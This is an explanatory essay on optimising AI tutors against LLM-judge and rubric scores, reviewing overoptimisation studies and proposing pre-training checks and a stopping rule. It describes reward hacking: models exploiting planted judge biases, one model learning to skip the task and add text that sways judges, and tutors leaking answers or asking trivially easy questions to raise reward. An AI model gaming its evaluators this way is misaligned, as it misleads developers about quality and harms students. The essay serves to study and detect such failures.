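A misjudged draft appears in 15% of sets of 16 drafts and 47% of sets of 64, and it gets the top score each time. Drafting more replies helps at first, but eventually makes the tutor worse than if it had sent its first draft. The team's 200 human ratings would include about two of these replies, which the team could easily dismiss as ordinary mistakes.

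*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the general case. When errors are normally distributed, optimisation has a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous differences in quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring items. How safely a team can optimise a judge's score therefore depends less on the judge's average error than on the size and frequency of its worst errors.

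### A cause left out

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher alters students' grades without changing what the students know.

A tutoring team could make a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose the judge gives high scores to sessions in which students write long explanations, and those students do learn more, but mainly because they already understood more. The team changes B so that it won't continue until the student has written 30 words. Scores rise, but typing 30 words doesn't give a confused student the understanding that led other students to write so much. At best the change has no effect on learning, and it does harm if students practise less or give up as a result.

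More accurate judging wouldn't prevent this, because the judge could already be scoring every session exactly as a teacher would.

### Replies written for the judge

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party has different aims from whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras.

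Reinforcement learning can raise a tutor's judge score without improving its teaching. The model writes several replies, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. If a tutor gives away the answer but says it is leaving the thinking to the student, and that claim raises its score, training will make such claims more common, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

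*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces opportunities for reward hacking to compression. A judge reduces many qualities to one number, so very different replies can receive the same score. A hint that addresses the student's misconception and one that only sounds patient might both get 5 out of 5. If the second kind is easier to generate, training will tend to produce more of it.

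### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model with 6 billion. They then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

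For best-of-$n$ selection, the large model's score followed the formula

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. The distance $d$ measures how much optimisation has changed the model's replies. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]}.$$

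Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of reply $y$ before and after optimisation, and the average is over replies from the optimised model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 16 gives a divergence of 1.84 and a $d$ of about 1.35.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Distance $d$ | Gain $R$ |
|---|---|
| 1.35 (best of 16) | 1.17 |
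| 5 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.40 |

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b = 5$ and falls to zero at $d = 10$, after which the model is worse than when it started. Best-of-16 selection is far short of the peak, which would require about 200 billion drafts per message. But if the judge were worse and $b$ were 0.5, the peak would come at $d = 1$, or about six drafts, and best-of-16 selection would already be past the peak.

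For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d(a - b \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, so the team couldn't train a similar model on 200 ratings. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart can't cause it under their assumptions. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

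The "true" quality in these curves was a larger reward model's score. The experiment shows that optimising against a small model can lower that score, but no human rated the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. For a tutor, the set-up also leaves out the difference between what teachers prefer and what students learn.

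The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve when models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for quality, and correcting for length didn't remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

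$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation requires more information than the data contain and risks lowering quality. More data raises this limit slowly. Under the study's upper bound, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 20,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about a third, even if every comparison is relevant to every message.

The formula closely fitted experiments with small reward models, although these again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using noisy feedback. The best-of-16 calculation may therefore be a better guide to real training than its simplicity suggests, at least while the judge's errors remain random.

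### Training on LLM judges and rubrics

More recent experiments use LLM judges with rubrics, like the team's. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of health questions.

The scores from both judges, Claude and GPT-4o-mini, rose until about step 240. Claude's score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. With science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Constant strictness by Claude wouldn't explain this divergence, because it would lower Claude's scores throughout rather than make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

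Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two possible causes: a judge that applies the rubric badly and a rubric that omits something important. To study the judge, they looked at criteria that a model had just begun to satisfy, according to the judge used in training. They then calculated the share of these new passes that all three members of a panel of frontier models rejected:

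| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new passes it gave were wrong by the panel's unanimous verdict. This can happen because agreement on a fixed sample is an average over all verdicts, while training selects for answers that the judge grades too generously.

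A third of the errors involved criteria with several parts, which the judge marked as met when the reply met only one part. A tutoring judge could make the same mistake with "asks the student to try the next step and waits for an answer" by passing a tutor that asks the student to try and then immediately solves the step.

The stronger judge largely fixed this problem but not the other one. The three-model panel preferred the trained medical model's replies to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded replies for including something, while less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content.

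How a team adds up the criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and found that the model's rubric score on a health benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An LLM assigned both scores.

The researchers attribute the fall in quality to the usual practice of adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. When they edited answers from the untrained model, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better on the physicians' criteria, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Requiring answers to meet groups of the same criteria together recovered about a third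 of the loss.

Suppose the team's rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. One reply withholds the answer, meets four other criteria and scores 5. Another gives the answer away but scores 8 by meeting other criteria, such as including praise, a definition and a recap. A tutor trained on the total score will learn to write the second kind of reply, even if every teacher considers withholding the answer essential.

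### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases deliberately. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise in the reply, to an ordinary judge's score, and tracked the score and the bonus separately.

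The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. Without a bonus, training on medical questions raised a health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, and with a bonus for particular words, it rose only to 44.4. The researchers suspect that in the two combinations where the model did not exploit the bonus, the rewarded feature was too rare for it to discover in the time available.

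Models learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the feature it favoured already tended to accompany good answers. This is a problem for tutoring because a warm tone or a closing question often accompanies good teaching. A judge that slightly overvalues such a feature may look accurate on existing replies, but training may exploit that feature first.

A stronger judge can also hide the problem without solving it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained other models on the judges' scores. Judges that scored without first reasoning agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on existing replies, but every model trained on them became overoptimised. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak that preceded it.

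Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, a second, stronger judge. But when the researchers read one model's output, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and add text that led judges to score it highly anyway. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark, which rated this model's creative writing above a baseline's about 90% of the time. A rising score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that quality has risen.

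This weakens all the evidence from training on LLM judges, since most of the separate evaluations also came from LLMs. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues has some independent support, because its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Still, none of these experiments trained a tutor. The medical results may exaggerate the risk to one, because medical answers can score higher by covering more topics, while a rubric for hints can easily penalise saying too much.

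### When optimising a judge score helps

Training on a judge's score often improves quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models trained on rubric scores also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These questions have fixed answers and are scored without a judge, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar gain on the same test, from 41.1% to 44.7%, after training on science rubrics using the ordinary sum of points. But this kind of training lowered the appropriateness of science answers by 11.2 points, so a model can become more accurate while its explanations get worse. Appropriateness rose by 16.0 points in writing, and the study does not establish why writing improved when medicine, science and dialogue did not.

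Smaller experiments also found benefits. In *Autorubric* (2026), training raised the average rubric score on 81 prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and made replies a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the higher score. *Autorubric* also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably exaggerates the gain. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked its results with two judges from other model families that were not given the rubric. Both preferred the rubric-trained versions, though by small margins.

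Whether optimising a judge score succeeds seems to depend partly on the quality of the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts peaked on an outside health benchmark at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while a model trained on a stronger judge's verdicts was still improving at the end of training. *RAR²* (2026) reports that dropping criteria on which the judge was unreliable improved results and brought the training signal closer to experts' assessments.

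The amount of optimisation also matters, but no single number of steps is safe for every setup. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score rose for about 240 steps, while in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50. Stopping early would have worked well in the first experiment but badly in the second.

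Choosing the higher-scoring of two systems, A and B, involves very little optimisation. The better of two random draws is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen system is unlikely to have a reply style that is new to the judge. But a developer who rewrites B's prompt every week and keeps whatever raises the score is also optimising, and the optimisation accumulates with each change kept.

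Even mild selection on a judge's scores does harm if those scores correlate negatively with the outcome that matters. If their correlation with learning were −0.15, sending the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would lower expected learning by 0.26 standard deviations. This could happen even if no reply were extreme and the tutor did not exploit its judge.

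## What happened when tutors were trained on teaching scores

A few groups have trained tutoring models on teaching scores. *The learner who does not learn* (Daniel Domínguez Figaredo and Rafael Fernández De la Cruz, October 2026) reports the clearest failure. They trained a model to raise a score for adapting lessons to the learner. The score rose, but educators rated the resulting lessons much lower than the originals.

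### A score from a lookup table

The score, called the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, did not come from an LLM judge. The tutor received a short description of a learner and had to plan five activities. For each activity, it made five decisions: how complex the content should be, what kind of thinking the task should require, how much support to give, how the learner should take part, and which approach to the subject to use. Each decision had four options, and the tutor wrote a short description of every choice.

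The researchers used theories of learning to build fixed tables that gave each option a score between −1 and 1, depending on the learner's situation. The index was the average of the 25 scores and ignored the descriptions. Many teaching rubrics also score separate moves against fixed criteria and average the results. The tables don't have an LLM judge's biases, such as favouring long replies or its own model family, so those biases can't explain what went wrong.

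For a beginner whose goal is to apply or analyse an idea, the tables score the complexity of the content like this:

| Option | Score for this goal | Score for a beginner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational exposition | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.25 |
| Structured explanation | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| Analytical treatment | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Critical, advanced engagement | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 |

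A teacher might start with foundational exposition, spend three activities on structured explanation and finish with analytical treatment. That plan averages 0.40 on the index, which is lower than the 0.50 for five activities of structured explanation with no progression.

This is true of any score built the same way. Let $s(a)$ be the score of option $a$, and let $a^*$ be the option with the highest score. Then for any five choices,

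$$\frac{s(a_1)+s(a_2)+\dots+s(a_5)}{5} \;\le\; s(a^*),$$

and choosing $a^*$ five times reaches the limit. Better tables wouldn't help, because the proof works for any values of $s$. It only requires that an option's score doesn't depend on what came before it.

The team's judge would have this problem if it scored each reply in isolation. The highest-scoring session would then be one excellent hint, repeated until the student gave up. A judge given the conversation can score the hint lower when it is repeated, so the proof doesn't apply to it, although it might still fail to detect the repetition.

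### The index rose and the ratings fell

The researchers first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 invented learners. Its plans had an average index of 0.29, compared with about 0.18 expected from choosing options at random. They then picked the 30 plans with the lowest index and the 8 with the highest.

Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to produce plans that scored higher. The training set covered 589 learners from the groups for whom Gemini had done worst, including the 30 with the lowest-scoring plans. Each training example combined the highest-scoring option for every decision with descriptions from a set of 100 phrases.

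Thirty-one educators rated plans from 1 to 5 without knowing the index or which plans had changed. In the first round they rated Gemini's 38 plans. Several weeks later they rated the set again, after the trained model's plans had replaced the 30 weakest. The other 8 were controls, since a general change in the educators' strictness would have affected their ratings too.

| Plans | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
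|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with the lowest index | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 controls, unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The model learned to choose the same option for all five activities at each decision point. It did this in every plan, both for the learners in its training data and for 200 new ones.

It also gave all 200 new learners the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice, whatever they already knew. Its average score for choosing the kind of task was 0.04, down from 0.24 for Qwen before training. The overall index, which measures how well a tutor adapts to learners, still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because scores for the other four decisions increased.

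That decision depended partly on the learner's stage of progress, which the descriptions barely conveyed, so the tutors' index scores relied partly on information they didn't have. Neither Gemini nor Qwen could identify the stage from the descriptions much better than chance, and a simple classifier trained on the descriptions' words did no better.

### How much of the fall was due to repetition

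The educators were asked for a plan's weakest aspect. Two human coders found complaints of monotony in 19% to 25% of the comments on the trained model's plans, compared with at most 3% for the original plans. Ratings that came with such a complaint averaged 2.2.

If we exclude the ratings from educators who complained of monotony, the trained model's plans still averaged only 3.2, so most of the fall from 4.46 remains. Some of the other educators may also have disliked the repetition but named something else as the weakest aspect. Still, another cause is plausible.

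Of the 750 descriptions in the trained model's plans, 748 were word-for-word copies of the stock phrases, which were written to fit any learner. Gemini's descriptions often referred to the learner's situation. The educators read the descriptions, which didn't affect the index, and a plan that never mentions the learner looks careless whatever activities it contains. The experiment can't separate the effect of the generic text from that of the repeated choices, because it didn't pair the high-scoring choices with descriptions written by the model itself.

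The switch from Gemini to Qwen may also have contributed to the fall. Before training, Qwen's plans for the 30 learners had almost the same index as Gemini's and were no more repetitive, but no educator rated them. If educators prefer Gemini's writing, the switch caused some of the fall.

The raters were graduate students with education degrees, not practising teachers, and they judged plans for invented learners. All 30 rated plans were for learners in the training set, for whom the model had memorised its answers. This may have made its descriptions worse than they would be for new learners, though the model repeated its choices with new learners too.

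Domínguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a measure can be valid for describing tutors and still be unsafe to optimise. The proof supports the claim about optimisation, but the ratings give little support to the claim about validity, because they had no detectable relationship with the index even before training. The rank correlation was −0.15, and educators rated the plans with the lowest index as highly as those with the highest. About 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so a relationship would have been hard to detect, but nobody has shown that the index measured what educators value in ordinary plans. A team that compared such a score with human ratings before training would have had a reason not to train on it.

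The proof identifies the highest-scoring plan but doesn't show that every training method will reach it. The model learned repetition from its training examples, which all contained it, rather than by searching for a higher score. Reinforcement learning does search for higher scores, but it might stop well short of the maximum.

### Letting the learner learn

An obvious fix is to let the learner change during the lesson. The researchers rescored the plans, assuming that the learner moved up a stage every two activities and had a sound basic understanding by the third. Repetition then remained the best plan in only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of learner, goal and subject.

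The revised score reduced the trained model's advantage over the original plans from 0.37 to 0.07, but the trained model still ranked higher. With faster or slower progress, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.15. Changes in the revised score were also unrelated to changes in the educators' ratings, so removing the incentive to repeat was not enough to make the index match those ratings. Nobody trained a tutor on the revised score, so we don't know what kind of plan that would produce.

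The researchers also trained models to correct only one of the five decisions, leaving the others varied. The best of these gained about a third as much as the fully trained model, and the researchers take this as evidence that a high index requires repetition. But a model that corrects one decision out of five should gain only about a fifth as much, so the comparison doesn't show that variety lowers the index. In the earlier example, the varied plan scored 0.40 out of a possible 0.50.

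### Rewarding a correct next answer

A score for teaching can be combined with a prediction of what the student will do. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a set of maths conversations. A human tutor had written one of them, and GPT-4o and two small Llama models wrote the others. Each reply received the score

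$$s = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability that the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly and $r$ is GPT-4o's overall rubric score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A separate model trained to track students' knowledge supplied the prediction. In the main experiment $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the two parts had equal weight.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies. They then trained it on 9,662 pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1, making the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely.

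| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | GPT-4o's rubric score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, prompted only | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, trained on the combined score | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer by a third compared with GPT-4o and had almost the same rubric score. When the researchers varied $\lambda$, putting more weight on the prediction generally lowered the rubric score. However, a tutor trained only on the rubric scored lower on it than one whose reward gave the prediction a quarter of the weight.

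The tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half-dozen. GPT-4o calculated the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to find the total. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 was. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 for GPT-4o's question and 0.84 for the trained tutor's.

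A smaller step may be better teaching for a student who is stuck, but a tutor can also raise $y$ by asking for arithmetic the student has known for years. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor sometimes did this, although its questions usually required more thought. The reward doesn't distinguish a helpful smaller step from a question that is too easy, because it depends on the student's next answer and not on what the student can do at the end.

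The two models that supplied the training scores also produced the results in the table. The prediction model was reasonably accurate on ordinary conversations. Given one correct and one incorrect response, it assigned the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. But GPT-3.5 played the students in those conversations, so the 76% figure is for predicting simulated students.

Two university students also rated 50 turns from each tutor without knowing which was which. They gave the trained tutor an average of 8.55 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the two students' ratings had a correlation of only 0.15. They agreed even less on which reply was most likely to lead to a correct answer, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06. This is modest evidence that people liked the trained tutor's replies.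 Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

### Solving the problem or giving it away

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on whole conversations to train Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor, with Llama 3.1 8B playing the student. For each of the 10,000 maths problems in the training set, the two models held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times with the conversation still in its prompt.

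The share of correct attempts formed one part of the reward, $r_{\text{sol}}$. For the other part, a larger Qwen model judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful, twice each. If all the verdicts were favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The total reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1).$$

Suppose students' attempts are correct 90% of the time with a tutor that gives away the answer, and 40% of the time with one that only hints. With $\lambda = 0$, the tutors' rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, so training favours giving the answer away. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the first tutor's reward falls to −0.6 and the second's stays at 0.4.

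The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems. Gemma 3, a model from a different family, judged leakage this time, and the reward model from *MathTutorBench* scored the teaching. Neither had supplied any of the training reward.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with leaked answers | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
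| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judge verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

Training on the solve rate alone tripled answer leakage. Since the conversation remained in the student's prompt, a problem counted as solved even if the tutor had supplied the answer. Tutors trained with weak penalties also used less obvious shortcuts, such as asking the student to add two numbers whose sum was the answer, even when prompted not to. Similarly, in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a plain chatbot improved practice scores but lowered exam scores.

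Adding the judges' verdicts helped. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the tutor did better than untrained Qwen on all three measures. With $\lambda = 1.5$, it leaked answers in about 5% of conversations and still nearly doubled the untrained tutor's gain in solve rate. The results don't change steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so small differences between settings may be noise.

The last row is closest to what the team would do if it trained only on its judge. The tutor trained without the solve rate in its reward had about as high a teaching score as the better mixed versions, but the simulated student gained less from it than from untrained Qwen. A team that looked only at the teaching score would have missed this. Similarly, Google's LearnLM 2.0 had the highest teaching score, 6.8, but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points.

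A lower solve rate may not be bad, however. A tutor that refuses to give answers may leave a problem unsolved while teaching the student something useful for the next one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the student only on the problem it had just discussed, and they note that a delayed test of transfer would be a better measure of learning.

The judges in this study read each whole conversation and accepted or rejected it. The adaptivity index paper cites the study as an example of scoring moves separately and averaging the results, which isn't quite right. When judges assess the whole conversation, repeating one good move isn't automatically the best strategy, so the repetition proof doesn't cover this training, though the training could fail in other ways.

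### Rewards for whole sessions

Scoring whole sessions makes it harder to tell which replies deserve the credit. If a student succeeds after ten turns, the third hint may have helped a lot or not at all. One solution is to run the rest of the session many times from the same point with a simulated student. Suppose a judge gives one hint 4 out of 5 and another 3, but the simulated student goes on to solve the problem in 30% of sessions after the first and 60% after the second. A reward based on the outcome will favour the second hint.

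In *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, Xin Shi and colleagues (2026) used simulated continuations of this kind to train a tutor that teaches by asking questions. According to Adak and colleagues, their work shows that high scores for single turns do not guarantee an effective session, and that tutors tuned to give direct answers can do well on task success but badly on teaching quality. These findings are good reasons to score more than one turn at a time, but they don't establish that students learn more from a tutor trained on whole sessions.

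*PEARL* (2026) uses a judge that reads the complete session with a simulated student and scores several qualities separately. *Sherpa* (2026) rewards the tutor for how much better the simulated student does after tutoring than without it, so problems the student could already solve earn the tutor little credit.

These session-level rewards resemble a measure of learning more closely than a rubric score for one reply does, but they also depend more on the simulated student. A judge can score a single hint without seeing a student's reaction, whereas the reward for a session can be no more realistic than the simulated student in it.

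### How simulated students differ from real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones using about 1,900 online conversations between trained tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a maths platform. At each turn, a model used the conversation so far to generate what the student might say next, and the researchers compared this with what the student had actually said.

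One method gave GPT-4.1 almost the same prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student. Another told GPT-5 mini how its responses would be assessed and let it reason before responding. Other methods trained small Llama models on real students' messages.

| Simulated student | Same kind of message as the real student | Correct or incorrect when the real student was | Same error when the real student made one |
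|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on real messages | 66% | 56% | 8.2% |
| The same, then trained on the measures | 68% | 57% | 5.8% |

Training on real messages improved the simulated students on most measures, but even the best one reproduced a real student's error only about one time in twelve. The final row shows the model after the researchers trained it further on the average of all their measures. Most measures improved, but the match on errors got worse. As with the adaptivity index, the average rose even though one of its parts declined.

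Even a perfect simulator would not score 100% on these measures, because two real children would often make different mistakes after the same conversation. The study doesn't report how often they would match. LLMs also supplied most of the labels, although the researchers found strong agreement with human experts. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths reviewed a sample of the responses and also found that prompted students performed poorly.

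The most important property of a simulated student for training a tutor is how it responds to different kinds of help. A simulator that makes unrealistic mistakes could still learn more from good hints than from bad ones, while one that sounds exactly like a twelve-year-old could learn equally well from both. Adak and colleagues call this property interventional fidelity and distinguish it from realistic behaviour in general. The comparison on Eedi doesn't measure it directly, because each real student received only one of the possible replies.

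An LLM playing a confused student usually knows the maths already, so it may produce the right answer after only a vague hint. Adak and colleagues list this leakage of competence among the main hazards of simulated students, along with fake confusion. They also report a 2025 study by Daria Martynova and colleagues in which teachers found LLM students unrealistically attentive.

### When the simulated student and the judge flatter each other

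If the simulated student is too easy to teach, the judge's score can also be too high. The transcript will show a student who was confused, received a hint and then solved the problem, so the judge may reasonably rate the hint as good.

Suppose the judge gives a session 4.5 if the student succeeds and 2.5 if not. A vague hint works on 80% of simulated students but only 30% of real ones. A hint that addresses the student's misconception works on 85% of simulated students and 60% of real ones.

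| Hint | Average score with simulated students | Average score with real students |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Addresses the misconception | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The better hint would have a 0.6-point advantage with real students, but in simulation its advantage is only 0.1, which a slight preference for friendlier wording could easily reverse. Training could then teach the tutor to give vague, friendly hints. The solve rate and the judge's score would both be high for the same reason, so their agreement might be mistaken for independent confirmation.

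Using the same model for the student and the judge can make this worse. If a certain kind of explanation is clear to that model, it will tend to succeed after receiving it as the student and score it highly as the judge. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that the same general-purpose LLM typically fills both roles, so the reward is only as reliable as that model's role-play.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Llama for the student, Qwen for the training judges and Gemma for the final check on leakage. But the tutor trained with only one student model, so it could have learned to produce whatever text helped Llama solve problems. The tests on new problems would not have revealed this if Llama was again the student.

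The study that rewarded correct next answers was more circular. GPT-3.5 simulated the students, GPT-4o wrote many of the replies that the tutor learned from, and GPT-4o also scored the results. GPT-4o rated its own replies slightly above the trained tutor's, while the two human raters preferred the trained tutor by about half a point. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was biased towards its own replies.

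### None of the trained tutors taught real students

Neither the index experiment nor the two 2025 training studies tested the tutors with real learners. The strongest evidence of harm is a fall in educators' ratings of plans for invented learners. The evidence of improvement comes from models, except for ratings of the replies by two university students, which barely agreed.

This makes it hard to say whether training on teaching scores usually works. Training failed in the index experiment and succeeded with a moderate penalty for leakage, but the two used different scores, training methods and evaluators, so the results don't contradict each other. Perhaps students would learn a lot from a tutor that can get Llama to solve problems without giving it the answers. They might also ignore the tutor's questions, as many students do with real chatbots, or give up after a few hints.

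Chung and colleagues measured learning in real students, but they optimised the choice of practice problems rather than a teaching score. Adak and colleagues report that in a five-month high school study, students whose problems adapted to them did better on a final exam taken without help than students who received a fixed sequence.

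## How to detect and limit the failure

A team that still wants to train tutor A on its judge's score has no proven method to follow, but it can make a failure easier to notice and undo, mostly by deciding before training what to measure and when to stop.

### Reading a perfect score before training

Before training anything, the team should work out what would get a perfect score and have teachers read an example, because training may produce replies unlike any in the logs. *The learner who does not learn* recommends that benchmarks for tutors publish such an example. If the example is a repeated activity or a fixed template, the score is unsafe to optimise.

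The team has to search for the replies that an LLM judge scores highest, because it can't calculate them as it could if the scores came from fixed tables. It could have A draft 64 replies to each of 20 student messages and keep the top-scoring draft for each. It could also give a strong model the rubric and ask for replies that would get full marks while teaching as little as possible.

Suppose a search for high-scoring replies finds "Great effort! What do you think the next step could be?", which the judge gives 5 out of 5 for almost every student message. The reply is warm and doesn't reveal the answer, but a stuck student learns nothing from it. The team should change the rubric and search again. It should also search for high-scoring sessions, because a score that averages separate replies can reward repeating the best one. Finding no such failures lowers the risk but doesn't remove it,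 since training may find high-scoring replies that the search missed.

### A stopping rule with numbers

During training, the team should save a copy of the tutor at fixed intervals and have teachers rate new replies from each copy. Yang and colleagues used a stronger LLM judge for such checks, but only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much as the judge in the reward. Early checks matter because, in one medical experiment, quality had already fallen sharply by step 50.

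The team can then plot the judge's average against the teachers' average. A teachers' average below the one predicted from the judge's scores is a better warning sign than a widening gap between the two. The team can check for this by applying the residual test for new systems to each saved copy. If each extra point of judge score has normally gone with half a point in teachers' ratings, the gap will widen even when training goes well.

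Suppose that before training, the judge's average for A is 3.85, the teachers' average is 3.45, and a line fitted to the ratings has a slope of 0.5. If the judge's average is later $J$, the predicted teachers' average is

$$3.45 + 0.5\,(J - 3.85).$$

Teachers rate 50 new replies at each check. The team decides in advance to stop if the average rating is at least 0.3 below the prediction at two checks in a row, and then to go back to the copy that teachers rated highest.

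| Training step | Judge's average | Teachers' average | Gap | Predicted teachers' average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 0.40 | 3.45 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 3.56 | 0.49 | 3.55 | −0.01 |
| 40 | 4.25 | 3.67 | 0.58 | 3.65 | −0.02 |
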